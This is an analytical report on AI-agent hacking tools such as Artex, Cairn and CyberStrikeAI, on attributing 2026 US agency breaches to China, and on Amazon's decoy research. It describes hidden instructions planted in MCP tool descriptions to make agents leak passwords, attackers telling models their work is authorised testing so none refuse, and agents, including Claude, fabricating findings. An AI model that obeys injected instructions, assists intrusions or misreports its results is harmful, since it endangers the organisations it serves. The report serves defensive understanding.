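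Much of this caution disappeared as other outlets repeated the story. Constantin writes that China-linked hackers were "most likely" behind the breaches, but the headline states it as fact. *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, refers to "sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI", which could lead readers to think the CIA's system was classified.

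No US agency had made the accusation publicly by the evening of 4 December, according to IANS. Pavithran points out in *US agency breaches raise alarm* that the FBI's November alert about Artex did not connect the tool with these breaches or blame China for them. A public accusation might not come with more evidence, but a named agency would be accountable if it was wrong.

YAC News notes that the officials described the hackers only as China-affiliated. The officials did not say whether the hackers worked for the Ministry of State Security (China's main civilian intelligence service), the military or a private contractor. In August 2026 the US Justice Department said that one such contractor, in Nanjing, had run hacking platforms for both the ministry and the military since at least 2018. If a company like that was responsible, identifying it would not by itself show who had ordered the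 work.

The Justice Department later corrected its August announcement, which had confused attempted intrusions with successful ones. The corrected version said that the contractor's tools had targeted the Senate and the Federal Reserve but that the hackers had not breached either. Anonymous remarks to a newspaper could contain the same error and deserve at least as much caution.

### From a Chinese-made tool to Chinese hackers

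The officials cited the use of Artex, other forensic details and the choice of targets as evidence, according to YAC News. The New York Post called the use of Artex in all three attacks a major sign of Chinese involvement, according to Inquisitr.

A tool's country of origin is poor evidence of who used it. Hackers used Cobalt Strike, an American product, in the SolarWinds compromise, which the US government blamed on Russia. Anyone can still get a copy of Artex, and the FBI says "a variety of malicious cyber actors" have used it. Microsoft's list of six groups includes North Koreans and criminals.

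Artex could still be useful evidence if China-linked hackers are more likely to use it than other possible attackers. Suppose an investigator starts with a 50% chance that China-linked hackers were responsible, and that they would use Artex in 40% of intrusions like this one, while other attackers would use it in 20%. Finding Artex would then double the odds, raising the chance to about 67%. If both groups would use it in 30% of cases, the chance would stay at 50%. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has published real ones.

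There are some reasons to think the real figures differ in the direction the officials suggest. Three of the six groups on Microsoft's list are China-linked. CrowdStrike found the China-linked group Vapor Panda using Artex for espionage, and IANS reports that a China-connected group that CrowdStrike described in October targeted foreign ministries in Latin America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, among others. Many of the groups known to use Artex to spy on governments are therefore connected with China. However, security companies have watched Chinese groups closely for years and may notice them more readily than others.

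The use of Artex in three breaches also does not provide three separate pieces of evidence about who was responsible. If one group carried out all three, its choice of tool is a single fact about that group. If several groups were involved, the shared tool may only show how popular Artex had become by November. The use of the same servers in all three breaches would be much better evidence, as it was when Microsoft investigated ConnectWise.

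It is also uncertain whether the hackers used Artex against the FBI and the Agriculture Department. In Inquisitr's account of the Times report, "likely" qualifies the whole claim that China-linked hackers using Artex attacked the police database, including the use of Artex. Because the tool is also part of the evidence for China's involvement, the case against China would weaken if investigators were wrong about it.

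Someone could also use Artex to make an attack look Chinese. In 2018, malware that disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea contained false traces pointing to North Korean hackers. US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. There is no public sign that anyone did this in the American cases, but other hackers will have more reason to use Artex if officials readily treat it as evidence of Chinese involvement.

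The other forensic details might show who was responsible, but the officials did not release them. The choice of targets is the strongest evidence of a foreign government's involvement for the intelligence system, weaker for the police database, and weakest for the system that pays farmers. The Agriculture Department holds information that a foreign government might want, including the reports that foreign owners of American farmland must file, but nobody has reported that the hackers reached them.

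Officials and researchers told the Times that it was unusual for Chinese operators to carry out so many successful intrusions at once, according to YAC News. Officials thought AI had most likely let the hackers carry out several in quick succession, Constantin reports. That is plausible, since Artex can work on many targets at once. But several unrelated groups that had all recently obtained the same tool could produce a similar run of breaches.

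### SpyCloud's research

SpyCloud, a security company in Texas, gave the Times its research on a server that the hackers appeared to be renting. YAC News reports that SpyCloud found activity on the server matched working hours in China.

Working hours are better evidence than the nationality of the tool's author, because they concern the people who were using the server. Investigators have relied on them for years. A single late night means little, but activity that starts and stops at the same times for weeks is unlikely to be a coincidence.

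However, the pattern indicates only a time zone, which China shares with Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia, the Philippines and Western Australia. Cambodia is one hour behind and North Korea is one hour ahead. Microsoft has seen North Korean groups using Artex, and YAC News reports that one of the criminal gangs using it is based in Cambodia. Unless the pattern was very precise, it would not rule out any of these groups. Hackers could also keep Chinese hours on purpose to mislead investigators.

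AI agents make working hours harder to interpret. An agent can keep working while its operator sleeps, so the times of the attacks may show little about where the operator lives. The times when a person logged in and gave instructions would be more useful. But if all activity on the server stopped every night even though the agents could have continued, that would suggest that someone was supervising them closely.

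The finding also depends on SpyCloud having identified the right server, which the hackers only "appeared" to be renting. Even a firm link between the server and one breach would not by itself show that the same people carried out the other two. Working hours also cannot distinguish a government employee from a contractor or a criminal who keeps office hours.

### China's reply

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the Times that Beijing opposed "the dissemination of disinformation for political purposes" and the use of cybersecurity "to smear China". He also called for countries to work together on new rules for AI and cybersecurity, according to IANS.

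China routinely denies accusations of this kind, and Pavithran reported Liu's statement as a denial. The quoted words reject the accusation in general terms but don't address any of the three breaches or the evidence about the server. YAC News notes that the embassy used similar language in August about the Nanjing contractor. A government would probably give the same answer whether or not it was responsible, so the statement doesn't help much in determining who was.

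### Doubts about how serious the breaches were

According to IANS, the Times reported that it was unclear how serious any of the breaches was, or whether the activity went beyond the "opportunistic probing" of similar past efforts. Joe Lin, who runs Twenty, an American maker of offensive cyber tools, told Nextgov/FCW that attackers who move this fast are "trading off on stealth" and depth, according to Constantin. If so, the hackers may have got into several systems without getting far into any of them.

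Opportunistic probing would also explain why the targets had so little in common. Agents that try thousands of government systems will get into the weakest ones, which could easily include an intelligence tool, a police database and a payment system for farmers. The list of victims would then mostly reflect which systems had weak defences, and would be much poorer evidence of what the hackers wanted. The officials' argument from the choice of targets is strongest if the hackers picked these systems deliberately, and it is not clear that they did.

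Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, took a middle position. He told the Times that China's security services have a long list of targets, including well-defended agencies, and are often among the first to use a better hacking tool. By this account, the hackers already wanted to get into the agencies, and Artex gave them more chances to try. This explanation fits the evidence reasonably well, but it describes how Chinese services usually behave and doesn't show that they were behind these breaches.

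Officials and specialists were more worried about what would come next. They largely saw the breaches as a precursor to a fast-growing threat from both criminals and intelligence agencies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China-linked Hackers Likely Breached US Agencies like FBI and CIA, Using AI* (2026). Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, described the news as "a call to action". He urged the administration to rebuild CISA, which had lost staff to job cuts and had gone nearly two years without a Senate-confirmed leader, AsiaOne reported.

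Trump sounded less concerned, telling Fox News, "We spy on China; they spy on us," and adding that he thought the United States did it better. IANS notes that he said this shortly before a summit with Xi Jinping in November, and so before officials made the accusation, though some coverage presented it as his response to the breaches.

The investigators may also have been short of staff. Sabin cites an NPR estimate from October that only 50 to 60% of the counterintelligence positions in the FBI's 56 field offices were filled. Counterintelligence agents look for foreign spies, so a shortage could slow the investigation into who was responsible and how much they took.

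### Other federal incidents that autumn

Several other government systems had trouble in the same months, and it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to AI hacking tools:

- **Military base freezers.** Nextgov/FCW reported in October that officials suspected Iran of a series of cyberattacks on freezers at military bases. The headlines on its stories don't mention an AI tool. French authorities blamed Iran for attacks the same month that raised the temperature of supermarket refrigerators, according to ABC News, which makes the suspicion more plausible.
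- **Homeland Security staff records.** A leak in October exposed contact details and job information of the department's personnel. A hacktivist group calling itself the Department of Peace claimed responsibility and said it was responding to plans for tougher immigration enforcement. Nextgov/FCW's summary of the leak does not connect it with an AI tool.
- **The FBI's jobs website.** ShinyHunters claimed this theft in September, and Greig reports that police later arrested several people. Neither Sabin nor AP connects it with an AI tool.
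- **The Treasury.** The department, whose Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, was among those that disclosed breaches in the weeks before CISA's alert. The alert named no victims, so it does not tie any Treasury breach to an AI tool.
- **Cyber Defense Command.** This is the one other case with a reported link to Artex, which comes from Nextgov/FCW's account of an intrusion into the military command.
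- **The NSA and the Federal Aviation Administration.** Both had technical outages in November. The administration blamed many of that month's outages on system upgrades, and AP saw no immediate sign that they were related to the breach of the police database.

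## What Amazon recorded and what its executives concluded

Officials have not released the evidence behind the federal breaches, but Amazon has published some of its own evidence about how attackers use AI agents. Most of it comes from decoys, fake systems that Amazon puts on the internet for attackers to find. In the autumn of 2026, these decoys recorded the working notes of agents running Artex. In a separate case, a decoy recorded an intruder that was probably an AI agent. These findings are the best public guide to what Amazon executives meant when they told Nextgov/FCW that attackers can move quickly and blend in.

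### MadPot

Amazon calls its decoy network MadPot. SecurityWeek's *AWS Using MadPot Decoy System to Disrupt APTs, Botnets* credits the idea to Nima Sharifi Mehr, a software engineer at AWS. Each decoy imitates a system that an attacker might want. Customers and employees have no reason to use it, so anyone who tries to log in is worth watching. Rama (2023) reported that by October 2023 MadPot had helped Amazon deal with attacks by Volt Typhoon, a China-linked group that has broken into American infrastructure, and Sandworm, which is part of Russian military intelligence.

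Antipov (2026) reports in *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации* that the network has tens of thousands of decoys and records about two billion interactions a day. An earlier AWS post put the daily figure at more than 750 million. Most interactions are probably automated scans, so the totals are a poor measure of how many attackers there are.

Decoys can record attacks that nobody else has noticed yet. On 17 October 2026, one recorded an attempt to exploit a pair of software flaws called PHP2Shell, four days before the public learned of them. But Amazon sees only the attackers who come to its decoys. An agent that tries everything it can find on the internet will probably touch several, but an attacker who spends weeks studying one government agency may never touch any. AWS also says attackers know that such systems exist, so it keeps changing how MadPot behaves to stop them recognising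 it.

### How the decoys captured agents' memory

CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, published the company's study of Artex on 13 November. Between 3 October and 5 November, MadPot captured requests from Artex agents that contained the agents' "operating memory" from attackers' campaigns.

A decoy could capture this because a language model doesn't remember one request when it receives the next. The program running the agent therefore has to send everything the model needs with each request, which usually includes the agent's instructions, its goal, its notes on what it has found and the results of its latest actions. Whoever receives the request, normally the company providing the model, can read all of this.

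The attackers were looking for AI gateways, according to Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026). A gateway passes an organisation's requests to one or more AI companies and holds the access keys that identify the organisation as a paying customer. An attacker who finds an unprotected gateway can steal the keys or send requests through it at the owner's expense. If the gateway is one of Amazon's decoys, Amazon receives the notes that the attacker's agents send to it.

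This is probably what happened, since Amazon is known to run similar decoys. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a decoy language-model server recorded someone directing a team of agents in a different operation. According to Estadão's *Ciberataques contra IAs aumentaram 800% em 2026, diz pesquisa*, the agents talked in a live chat channel and divided up work such as guessing passwords, looking for open connections and committing cryptocurrency fraud.

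The captured memory makes the Artex study more informative than most decoy research. A decoy normally records only what an attacker does to it, but an agent's notes can also cover what it has been doing elsewhere. Amazon got similar insight into the FortiGate campaign when it found the attacker's files on an exposed server.

The notes are still better evidence of what the attackers wanted than of what they achieved. Artex agents could invent findings, as Claude did during the espionage campaign, so an agent's note that it had stolen a working key would need checking against the records of the company that issued it.

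### Stolen keys and false faces

In the larger of the two campaigns Greig describes from the study, the attackers searched for keys to AI models. Amazon called the operation "self-sustaining" because stolen keys paid for the search.

An attacker who pays for every call to a model has some reason to choose targets carefully. If a victim pays instead, the attacker can let agents try thousands of unpromising systems, as long as they find new keys faster than the owners cancel old ones.

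Using stolen keys also makes AI companies' account bans less effective, because the accounts belong to legitimate customers. A ban would cut off the customer, and the attacker could switch to another stolen key. The AI company's records would also point to the customer, so investigators would have to work out who sent the requests.

Gateways, like ConnectWise's backup service, are attractive targets because one break-in can give access to many other things. Antipov notes that a compromised gateway can expose systems well beyond the service itself, and that the AI search company Perplexity recently faced a similar hunt for keys. McCarthy and Ramati also cite Wiz's research on what it called "Black October", which linked nine incidents that AI developer platforms had disclosed. These cases involved real companies, so the interest in AI services is not limited to Amazon's decoys.

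The second campaign targeted cryptocurrency exchanges. Financial rules require many exchanges to verify their customers' identities, which they often do by comparing an identity document with the customer's face on camera. The attackers tried to defeat these checks by feeding deepfakes (AI-generated images or video of a person) into them live. Someone who passes under a false identity can use the account to move stolen money. Greig does not report whether any exchange was fooled.

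Amazon attributed the activity to "disparate Chinese-nexus threat groups". "Disparate" suggests that the groups were not working together, and "nexus" means only some connection with China. The study's title refers to "cybercrime campaigns", a label that fits the theft of keys and the attacks on exchanges better than espionage does. So Amazon's wording doesn't support a claim that the Chinese government was behind either campaign. Greig's account doesn't include any grounds for the attribution.

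Amazon described the theft of keys as large, but Greig doesn't give the number of keys, victims or attackers. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* points out that the evidence comes from decoys, not from victims' investigations, and that little is known about the effect on victims.

These attackers may also not have been typical Artex users. If the decoys posed as AI gateways, they would mainly have attracted people looking for AI gateways. Someone using Artex to steal medical records would have had little reason to visit. The study is good evidence that some groups use Artex to hunt for AI keys, but it can't show what share of Artex users do.

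Moses concluded that frameworks like Artex had moved from experiments to "sustained, multi-objective offensive operations that run with minimal human intervention". He also warned that smaller groups could now run several campaigns at once on a scale they couldn't manage before. Amazon watched the activity for 34 days and found campaigns with different aims, so "sustained" and "multi-objective" seem fair. "Minimal human intervention" is less certain, because an agent's memory wouldn't show the work people did outside the program, such as choosing which stolen keys to use or selling accounts. It would include many of the instructions people gave the agent, though, which is better evidence than Amazon would usually have.

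### The intruder that took 94 actions

Amy Herzog, chief information security officer of AWS, published a different case on 3 December. An intruder took 94 actions against a decoy in 12 minutes and 42 seconds, or about one every eight seconds.

The decoy posed as a server using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Amazon had given it fake tools for supplying cloud credentials and running commands. The intruder asked for a list of the tools. Within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions, it had chosen the one that supplied credentials, and within ten seconds it was testing the fake credentials.

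The intruder then acted much as a human intruder would. It tried to set up a way to get back in, looked through the storage and user accounts, and asked for a key to Bedrock, the Amazon service that sells access to AI models. It also tried five ways of copying out fake data that Amazon had created as bait, switching methods when one failed. Amazon found no syntax errors in the 94 actions.

Amazon judged "with moderate confidence" that this was an autonomous AI agent. According to Faisal and Antipov, it reasoned that a person would have needed much longer to understand tools they had never seen. An ordinary script, which follows prewritten steps, could have matched the speed but would not normally be able to use unfamiliar tools. The timing was also uneven. About a quarter of the actions came less than half a second apart, while the longest pauses lasted 30 to 68 seconds and coincided with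 changes of tactics.

The argument against a person typing each command is very strong, but it is weaker against a script. A program that searched the descriptions for words such as "credentials" might have picked the same tool, and the attacker could have looked at the decoy earlier from another address and prepared for it. The speed of the first choice counts slightly against a large language model, since many take longer than a third of a second to start answering, though a small, fast model could have done it.

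The pauses of 30 to 68 seconds are consistent with an AI agent working out what to do next, but they are also long enough for a person to read a short summary and type a new instruction. The evidence that an AI was involved is therefore stronger than the evidence that it was working alone, and "moderate confidence" seems about right.

Much of the coverage dropped the qualification. Faisal explains the qualification clearly, but under a headline stating that AWS "caught an AI agent". 林 (2026), in *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令*, presents the agent's involvement as fact. Estadão goes further and takes the case to show that autonomous agents can carry out complete intrusions in under 13 minutes.

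That last claim is wrong about what the time measures. Amazon designed the decoy to give intruders credentials when they asked, so the time doesn't include finding a way into a well-defended system, which is often the slowest part of an intrusion. The case does show how quickly an intruder can work with credentials that appear to be valid, which is useful to know because stolen credentials are common. Faisal reports that no AWS customer suffered a breach in this incident.

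Antipov, Faisal and 林 do not mention Artex. Amazon had published its Artex study less than three weeks earlier and knew what the tool's activity looked like, so it had good reason to name Artex if it recognised it. The case is therefore evidence about AI agents in general, and the figure of 12.7 minutes cannot be attributed to Artex.

### Attacks on AI software

The 3 December publication also contained figures on attacks against AI software. MadPot recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in such software in the first quarter of 2026 (林 gives 689,000) and 6.2 million in the third quarter, an increase of roughly 800%. Attempts against the other technologies Amazon monitors rose by about 80%.

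These figures count attacks on AI systems, whether or not the attackers used AI, so they don't measure the growth of AI hacking tools. The two may be connected, since people who run agents want free access to models. A count of attempts also depends on how many decoys imitate AI software and how often each attacker tries. One agent can make thousands of attempts, so the number of attackers probably rose by much less than 800%.

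Estadão reports that more than 70% of the methods used against AI software were new to MadPot's records, and that nearly half targeted flaws disclosed in 2026. Much of that software is itself new, so new methods of attacking it are to be expected and don't necessarily show that attackers have become more inventive.

In August an attacker altered a decoy MCP server so that its tool descriptions contained hidden instructions. An organisation's AI agent might read such instructions and obey them, for example by sending passwords to the attacker without alerting the user. Amazon thought the attacker was testing the technique for later use.

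The median time before a new decoy received its first attack aimed at AI software fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes by 2026, and the fastest attack came 87 seconds after Amazon switched the decoy on.

For years, internet-facing systems have come under attack within minutes of being connected. AWS wrote in 2023 that outsiders found a new decoy within about 90 seconds, and Computer Weekly reported that a decoy with a fresh vulnerability would come under attack within three minutes. AI software now seems to face the same danger. An organisation can't safely connect either kind of system first and secure it the next day. Amazon recommends putting protections in place before connecting AI services to the internet.

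### Moving fast and blending in

DiMolfetta's article, which reported the Amazon executives' claims about speed and blending in, came out between the two Amazon publications. Amazon's findings support the claim about speed well. The intruder in the 94-action case tested its credentials within ten seconds. A security analyst who opened an alert about the first action 15 minutes later would have found the intruder no longer active. Moses had earlier told Computer Weekly that Amazon measured itself by its "mean time to defence", which had to be minutes or even seconds. According to Estadão, Herzog thinks the basic principles of security still hold but defenders must now apply them at machine speed.

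The claim about blending in looks harder to defend, because attacks with such tools are "noisy", as McCarthy and Ramati put it. The tool should also be easy to spot because, according to the FBI, the word "artex" sometimes appears in file names and in the labels that the program attaches to its traffic.

But a noisy attacker can still go unnoticed in at least three ways. One is by blending in with other traffic. If Amazon's decoys alone record two billion interactions a day, any large agency must receive many scans that lead to nothing, and its staff can't investigate each one. A burst of requests from an agent may look like another scan until one of the requests succeeds.

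Attackers can also look like legitimate users once they are inside. The intruder in the 94-action case listed storage and user accounts, as a cloud administrator might. Each action used valid credentials, so someone reviewing any one of them would have little reason to object. The pace and combination of the actions stood out, but security staff can see those only if they look at many actions together. The FBI similarly describes agents as deciding quickly, rapidly changing failed requests and using new credentials as soon as they find them.

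A defender who searches the traces only for the tool's original name will miss renamed forks and anyone who has changed the labels.

On this reading, the executives' two claims are consistent, because traces help stop an attack only if someone sees them in time, which is less likely when the attack is fast.

It is less clear how far this applies to government. Amazon recorded attempts against decoys that held nothing real, and none of its findings shows how an attacker got into a federal agency, how long it took or whether anyone noticed. Unlike the decoys, agencies have staff watching their networks and controls that an attacker must get past, but they also have old systems, many users and credentials that may already be for sale.

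Amazon's executives may have seen attacks on government customers that they couldn't discuss. In 2013 AWS won a CIA cloud-computing contract worth up to $600 million, and it also sells services to many other agencies. The executives' judgement could therefore rest on better evidence than the decoys provide, but outsiders can't check that evidence.

The same business gives Amazon a reason to emphasise the danger. MadPot's data feeds several security products that AWS sells, including GuardDuty, which looks for signs of intrusion in customers' accounts. A warning that people can no longer react fast enough also gives customers a reason to buy automated defences. But Amazon has a reason to play down the danger too, since it sells access to AI models and would not benefit if customers came to associate AI agents mainly with hacking.

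Most of Amazon's advice doesn't require an Amazon product. Amazon recommends requiring authentication on every AI service, giving each program only the access it needs, using credentials that expire and watching for unexplained use of computing power. These steps would make an organisation harder to attack even if Amazon has overestimated the speed of the agents.

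## Other AI hacking tools found in intrusions

Artex is the best-known AI hacking tool, but attackers use several others. ABC News notes that "Artex" has become a name for AI hacking tools in general. An official who tells a reporter that hackers used Artex may therefore mean that investigators found traces of Artex itself, or only that they found a tool of that kind. The reports on the federal breaches don't show which the officials meant.

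The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) was calling this class of tools "agentic offensive frameworks" by 30 October 2026, a month before CISA's alert. It described penetration-testing frameworks that attackers had used for "highly-automated intrusions". *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, contrasts "autonomous multi-agent frameworks" with basic prompting, a description that excludes chatbots.

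McCarthy and Ramati list Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and HexStrike as frameworks that attackers have used in real intrusions. They separately mention general-purpose harnesses, such as Hermes, and systems that attackers build for themselves. The boundary between these categories isn't sharp, and HexStrike is close to it. HexStrike mainly connects a language model that the user already has to a large collection of security tools, whereas Artex comes with its own planner and workers. Criminals had adopted HexStrike by September 2025, but it has no known government victim.

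### CyberStrikeAI

A programmer in China who uses the name Ed1s0nZ wrote CyberStrikeAI, which came out eight months before Artex. Its stated purpose is similar to that of Artex. *Microsoft links ISP intrusion to CyberStrikeAI console* (Daws, 2026) calls it an "AI-native penetration testing platform". CyberStrikeAI draws on many existing tools, whereas Artex builds on a single scanner.

The most precise timings for CyberStrikeAI come from *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds*, which reconstructs an intrusion into Amazon's cloud. Elastic, which sells log-search software, worked from CloudTrail, the AWS service that records when each request to a customer's account arrived and which identity (a user or program with its own permissions) made it. The intrusion involved eight identities and four accounts over 16 days. At one point the intruder sent 56 requests in 141 milliseconds.

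That is one request every 2.5 milliseconds, far too fast for a language model to have read each answer before sending the next request. More likely, the agent wrote or started a short script that sent them all together. Such scripts are a common way to find out what a stolen credential permits and don't require AI, so the burst alone is poor evidence for Elastic's description of the intrusion as "AI-run".

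The burst took up about a ten-millionth of the 16 days. Other parts of an intrusion are much slower. A model takes seconds or minutes to process the results and select the next step. If one credential doesn't give enough access, the intruder has to find another, and with eight identities involved this may have happened several times. The operator also has to sleep, sort through stolen data and perhaps attack other victims. A working credential may go unused for days.

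Researchers at Unit 42, the threat-intelligence arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw the same stopping and starting elsewhere. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which attackers handed intrusions over to AI agents. In one of them, the agent was active for only 140 minutes across two days but ran about 800 different commands, or one every ten or eleven seconds of activity, according to *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026). Another campaign lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands, an average of about one every two minutes. The targets included government, but Faisal doesn't name the tools, so these campaigns can't be counted as cases of CyberStrikeAI.

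The length of an intrusion can matter more to a defender than the speed of its fastest part. Nobody could have interrupted the 141-millisecond burst that Elastic found, but the victim had up to 16 days to notice the intruder and cancel the credentials. How much that would have helped depends on when the intruder took what they came for.

The second case left defenders much less time to respond. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 1 December 2026) describes Microsoft's investigation of an attack on an internet service provider. The intruders were querying subscriber records within seven minutes of their first command (Waqas, *Microsoft Links Linux Attack at Internet Provider to CyberStrikeAI*, 2026). Within 13 minutes, they had also planted programs for controlling three more servers (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack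 That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026). The whole attack took a few hours, and many of its steps ran at the same time (Geller, *Attackers use AI to target Linux systems at key firms*, 2026).

These times start from the first command on the provider's server, so they exclude the time the intruders spent finding a way in. But they suggest that an organisation that takes an hour to respond to an alert could lose its customer records before it responds.

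ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) reports that the compromised servers could not connect directly to the outside, and that the operation set up a relay inside the network within minutes to get around this. The workaround is better evidence of an AI agent than the attack's speed, because a prepared script could have done this only if its author had foreseen the problem, though a skilled person could have done it too. Microsoft concluded that AI had assisted with parts of the work and did not call the attack fully autonomous.

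Microsoft tied the attack to CyberStrikeAI by linking the attackers' infrastructure to a running copy of the tool. As in the FortiGate campaign, the attackers fairly clearly had the tool, but it is less clear which steps it carried out.

No government victim of CyberStrikeAI has been confirmed. Microsoft saw the same behavior in seven other intrusions, and ThreatRoundup lists a government body, a national rail operator and two universities among the victims. But Geller describes those seven only as likely AI-enabled, and similar behavior doesn't identify the tool, since different agents may carry out a task in similar ways.

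### AntiFox

AntiFox is a fork of Artex 0.1.1, an early version, and its developer is also Chinese, according to TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft*. Like Artex, it is an open-source platform for penetration testing, and TechRadar describes no feature that distinguishes the two. Two companies could reasonably report different totals of Artex attacks for the same month, depending on whether they include AntiFox attacks.

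In November 2026, the security company Arctic Wolf reported that attackers were running their own copies of AntiFox on servers rented from Alibaba Cloud and using them to steal cloud credentials. Some attackers first broke into victims' web servers, by means Arctic Wolf could not determine, then searched the applications' files for passwords and tried to use any they found to enter internal databases. Others already had valid AWS credentials and used AntiFox to list the accounts, permissions, databases and storage those credentials could reach.

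The attackers reached secrets belonging to live services even though AWS refused some of their requests, according to eSecurity Planet's *AntiFox-Linked AWS Attacks Access Secrets Despite Blocked API Calls* (2026). Cloud systems check permissions for each request, so a refusal protects one resource but leaves the intruder free to try others, and an agent will keep trying. A security team that sees a series of refusals might conclude that its controls worked and miss the one request that succeeded. eSecurity Planet adds that gaps in CloudTrail can affect detection. The same gaps would limit any reconstruction based on CloudTrail, including Elastic's.

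Amazon replied that its services had "operated as designed" and that the attackers had taken the credentials from customers' own applications. This is consistent with Arctic Wolf's findings, which describe no flaw in AWS. Amazon's customers therefore can't rely on Amazon alone to prevent this kind of theft. Arctic Wolf did not name the victims, and no government victim of AntiFox is known.

### Cairn

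Cairn, an open-source testing framework from China, influenced Artex and does much the same job, according to Sabin (2026) in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*.

*Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) describes how Cairn runs a model in a loop instead of using a planner to divide up the work. The model reviews the facts it has confirmed, chooses one action and carries it out, and Cairn records the result as a new fact. The loop ends when the model decides it has met the goal, no options remain, or the operator stops it.

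Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (12 November 2026) gives the fullest account of Cairn in use. Chinese-speaking attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. Seven targets were in the semiconductor and advanced manufacturing supply chain, three worked in defence or defence policy, and four were human rights or civil society groups. Unit 42 judged with moderate confidence that the operations were intelligence collection linked to China. The mix of targets supports that judgement, because human rights groups have little to offer attackers seeking money.

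The attackers gained access or took data at 10 of the 19, a much higher success rate than Microsoft described for Storm-0940, most of whose targeting failed. The break-ins varied widely in depth. At a semiconductor company, the intruders created administrator accounts. At an industry standards body, they obtained dozens of working credentials and overwrote a document in a live ballot. At an American teachers' union, Cairn's log recorded access to more than a million member records. That figure comes from the attackers' own software, and agents have exaggerated their findings before, so the union would need to confirm it.

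Unit 42 thinks one person or a small team was behind all 25 operations, attacking the 19 organisations within two weeks. Individual operations lasted between 20 minutes and more than 50 hours, often after the attackers had typed little more than a website's name and a one-line goal. This is probably the best public evidence that such tools let a few people attack many organisations at once. It is weaker evidence that the agents worked unaided, because one task included a supplier's remote-access addresses and shared passwords that somebody had gathered beforehand.

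The attackers ran 13 operations on the Chinese model GLM 5.2 and 12 on two versions of DeepSeek V4. They appear to have compared the models, using the more capable DeepSeek version to retry targets that the cheaper one had failed to breach. They told the models that the work was authorised testing, and none of them refused. If that is typical, well-defended organisations have some reason to worry about better models, since the attackers could return to the same targets with each new release.

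According to Unit 42, this campaign exploited familiar weaknesses, and AI increased the number of attacks but not their sophistication. However, IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* (2026) reports a second Cairn case in which, according to Amazon, agents found a previously unknown flaw in medical-imaging software in 11 minutes. They then used it to reach university servers and take full control. The 11 minutes in the headline refer to finding the flaw, not to gaining root access.

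The case shows that Cairn can find a new example of an old type of mistake in a fairly obscure program. IBTimes UK lists the flaw as a path traversal, which programmers have known about for decades, and specialised research software tends to get less scrutiny than a web browser or an operating system. This is still a serious ability, because universities and hospitals run so many such programs. An agent that can find new flaws is also a bigger problem than one that only tries old ones, because no one has a fix ready.

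Sabin reports a third case, in which Google found that hackers had used Cairn in an intrusion into the US aerospace sector. None of these accounts identifies a government agency as a victim of Cairn. The closest victim to a government agency is a programme connected with defence policy, where Unit 42 found that the attackers had exposed about 500 user records. Some records included military or government email addresses, which could help a spy decide whom to approach or deceive.

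### How fast successful attacks are growing

On 23 November, McCarthy and Ramati wrote that there had been "explosive growth in successful agentic attacks" in three weeks. Wiz counts incidents that companies have disclosed and that its researchers consider related. It had linked nine by the end of October and added twenty more in the next three weeks. If the first nine all became public during October, the rate rose from about two a week to nearly seven. Requests to Wiz's incident-response team also tripled.

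These figures point to a real increase, but they measure disclosures, which can rise faster than attacks. Once Wiz published its first nine cases, other companies knew what to look for and had less to lose by admitting a breach. Sabin notes that the developer platform Railway and the blockchain company Chainstack both reported attacks involving Artex in the second week of November. Some disclosures may also concern older intrusions, and one group of attackers can cause many disclosures. Wiz was tracking a dozen campaigns and tied one of them, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations.

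Some outside evidence supports the rise in requests for help. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat-intelligence group, told Sabin that response firms around the world were stretched to capacity and that some were turning cases away. He isn't a fully independent source, because Google owns Wiz. Response firms also handle urgent cases that don't involve AI. Sabin describes an attack, apparently carried out without AI, that infected about 178 major websites in less than a day through a shared supplier.

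The campaign that Wiz tied to more than a dozen organisations shows why such attacks are hard to count. The operator sent almost every request through a different home or office internet connection, using more than 220 addresses against a single target. A victim looking only at addresses would see hundreds of seemingly unrelated visitors. But the agents also labelled their work as penetration testing and numbered their tasks in a sequence that continued from one victim to the next. These labels and numbers helped Wiz recognise separate incidents as one campaign, which a single victim could not have done from its own records.

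McCarthy and Ramati also use the operator's leaked logs to describe one attack from both sides. A victim's records show which requests arrived and which succeeded, and an operator's logs can add what the operator asked the tool to do, which attempts failed before reaching the victim, and how often the operator had to step in. This evidence would settle most arguments about the tools' autonomy, but the public accounts of the federal breaches did not include it.

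According to McCarthy and Ramati, Artex left its console open to the internet by default, often with the original password, and many users never changed these settings. That probably explains why scanners found so many exposed consoles.

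## FBI warnings and tests of defences

The FBI published a warning about Artex on 13 November 2026 and another about AI-run attacks in general on 5 December. The second came a day after the Times reported that China-linked hackers had probably breached the bureau's police database.

### The two warnings compared

In the November alert, the FBI said that various hackers had used Artex since at least August against organisations in ten sectors, including government. It warned of the danger to neglected systems and suppliers. It also warned that attackers might finish before defenders could organise a response, since some intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

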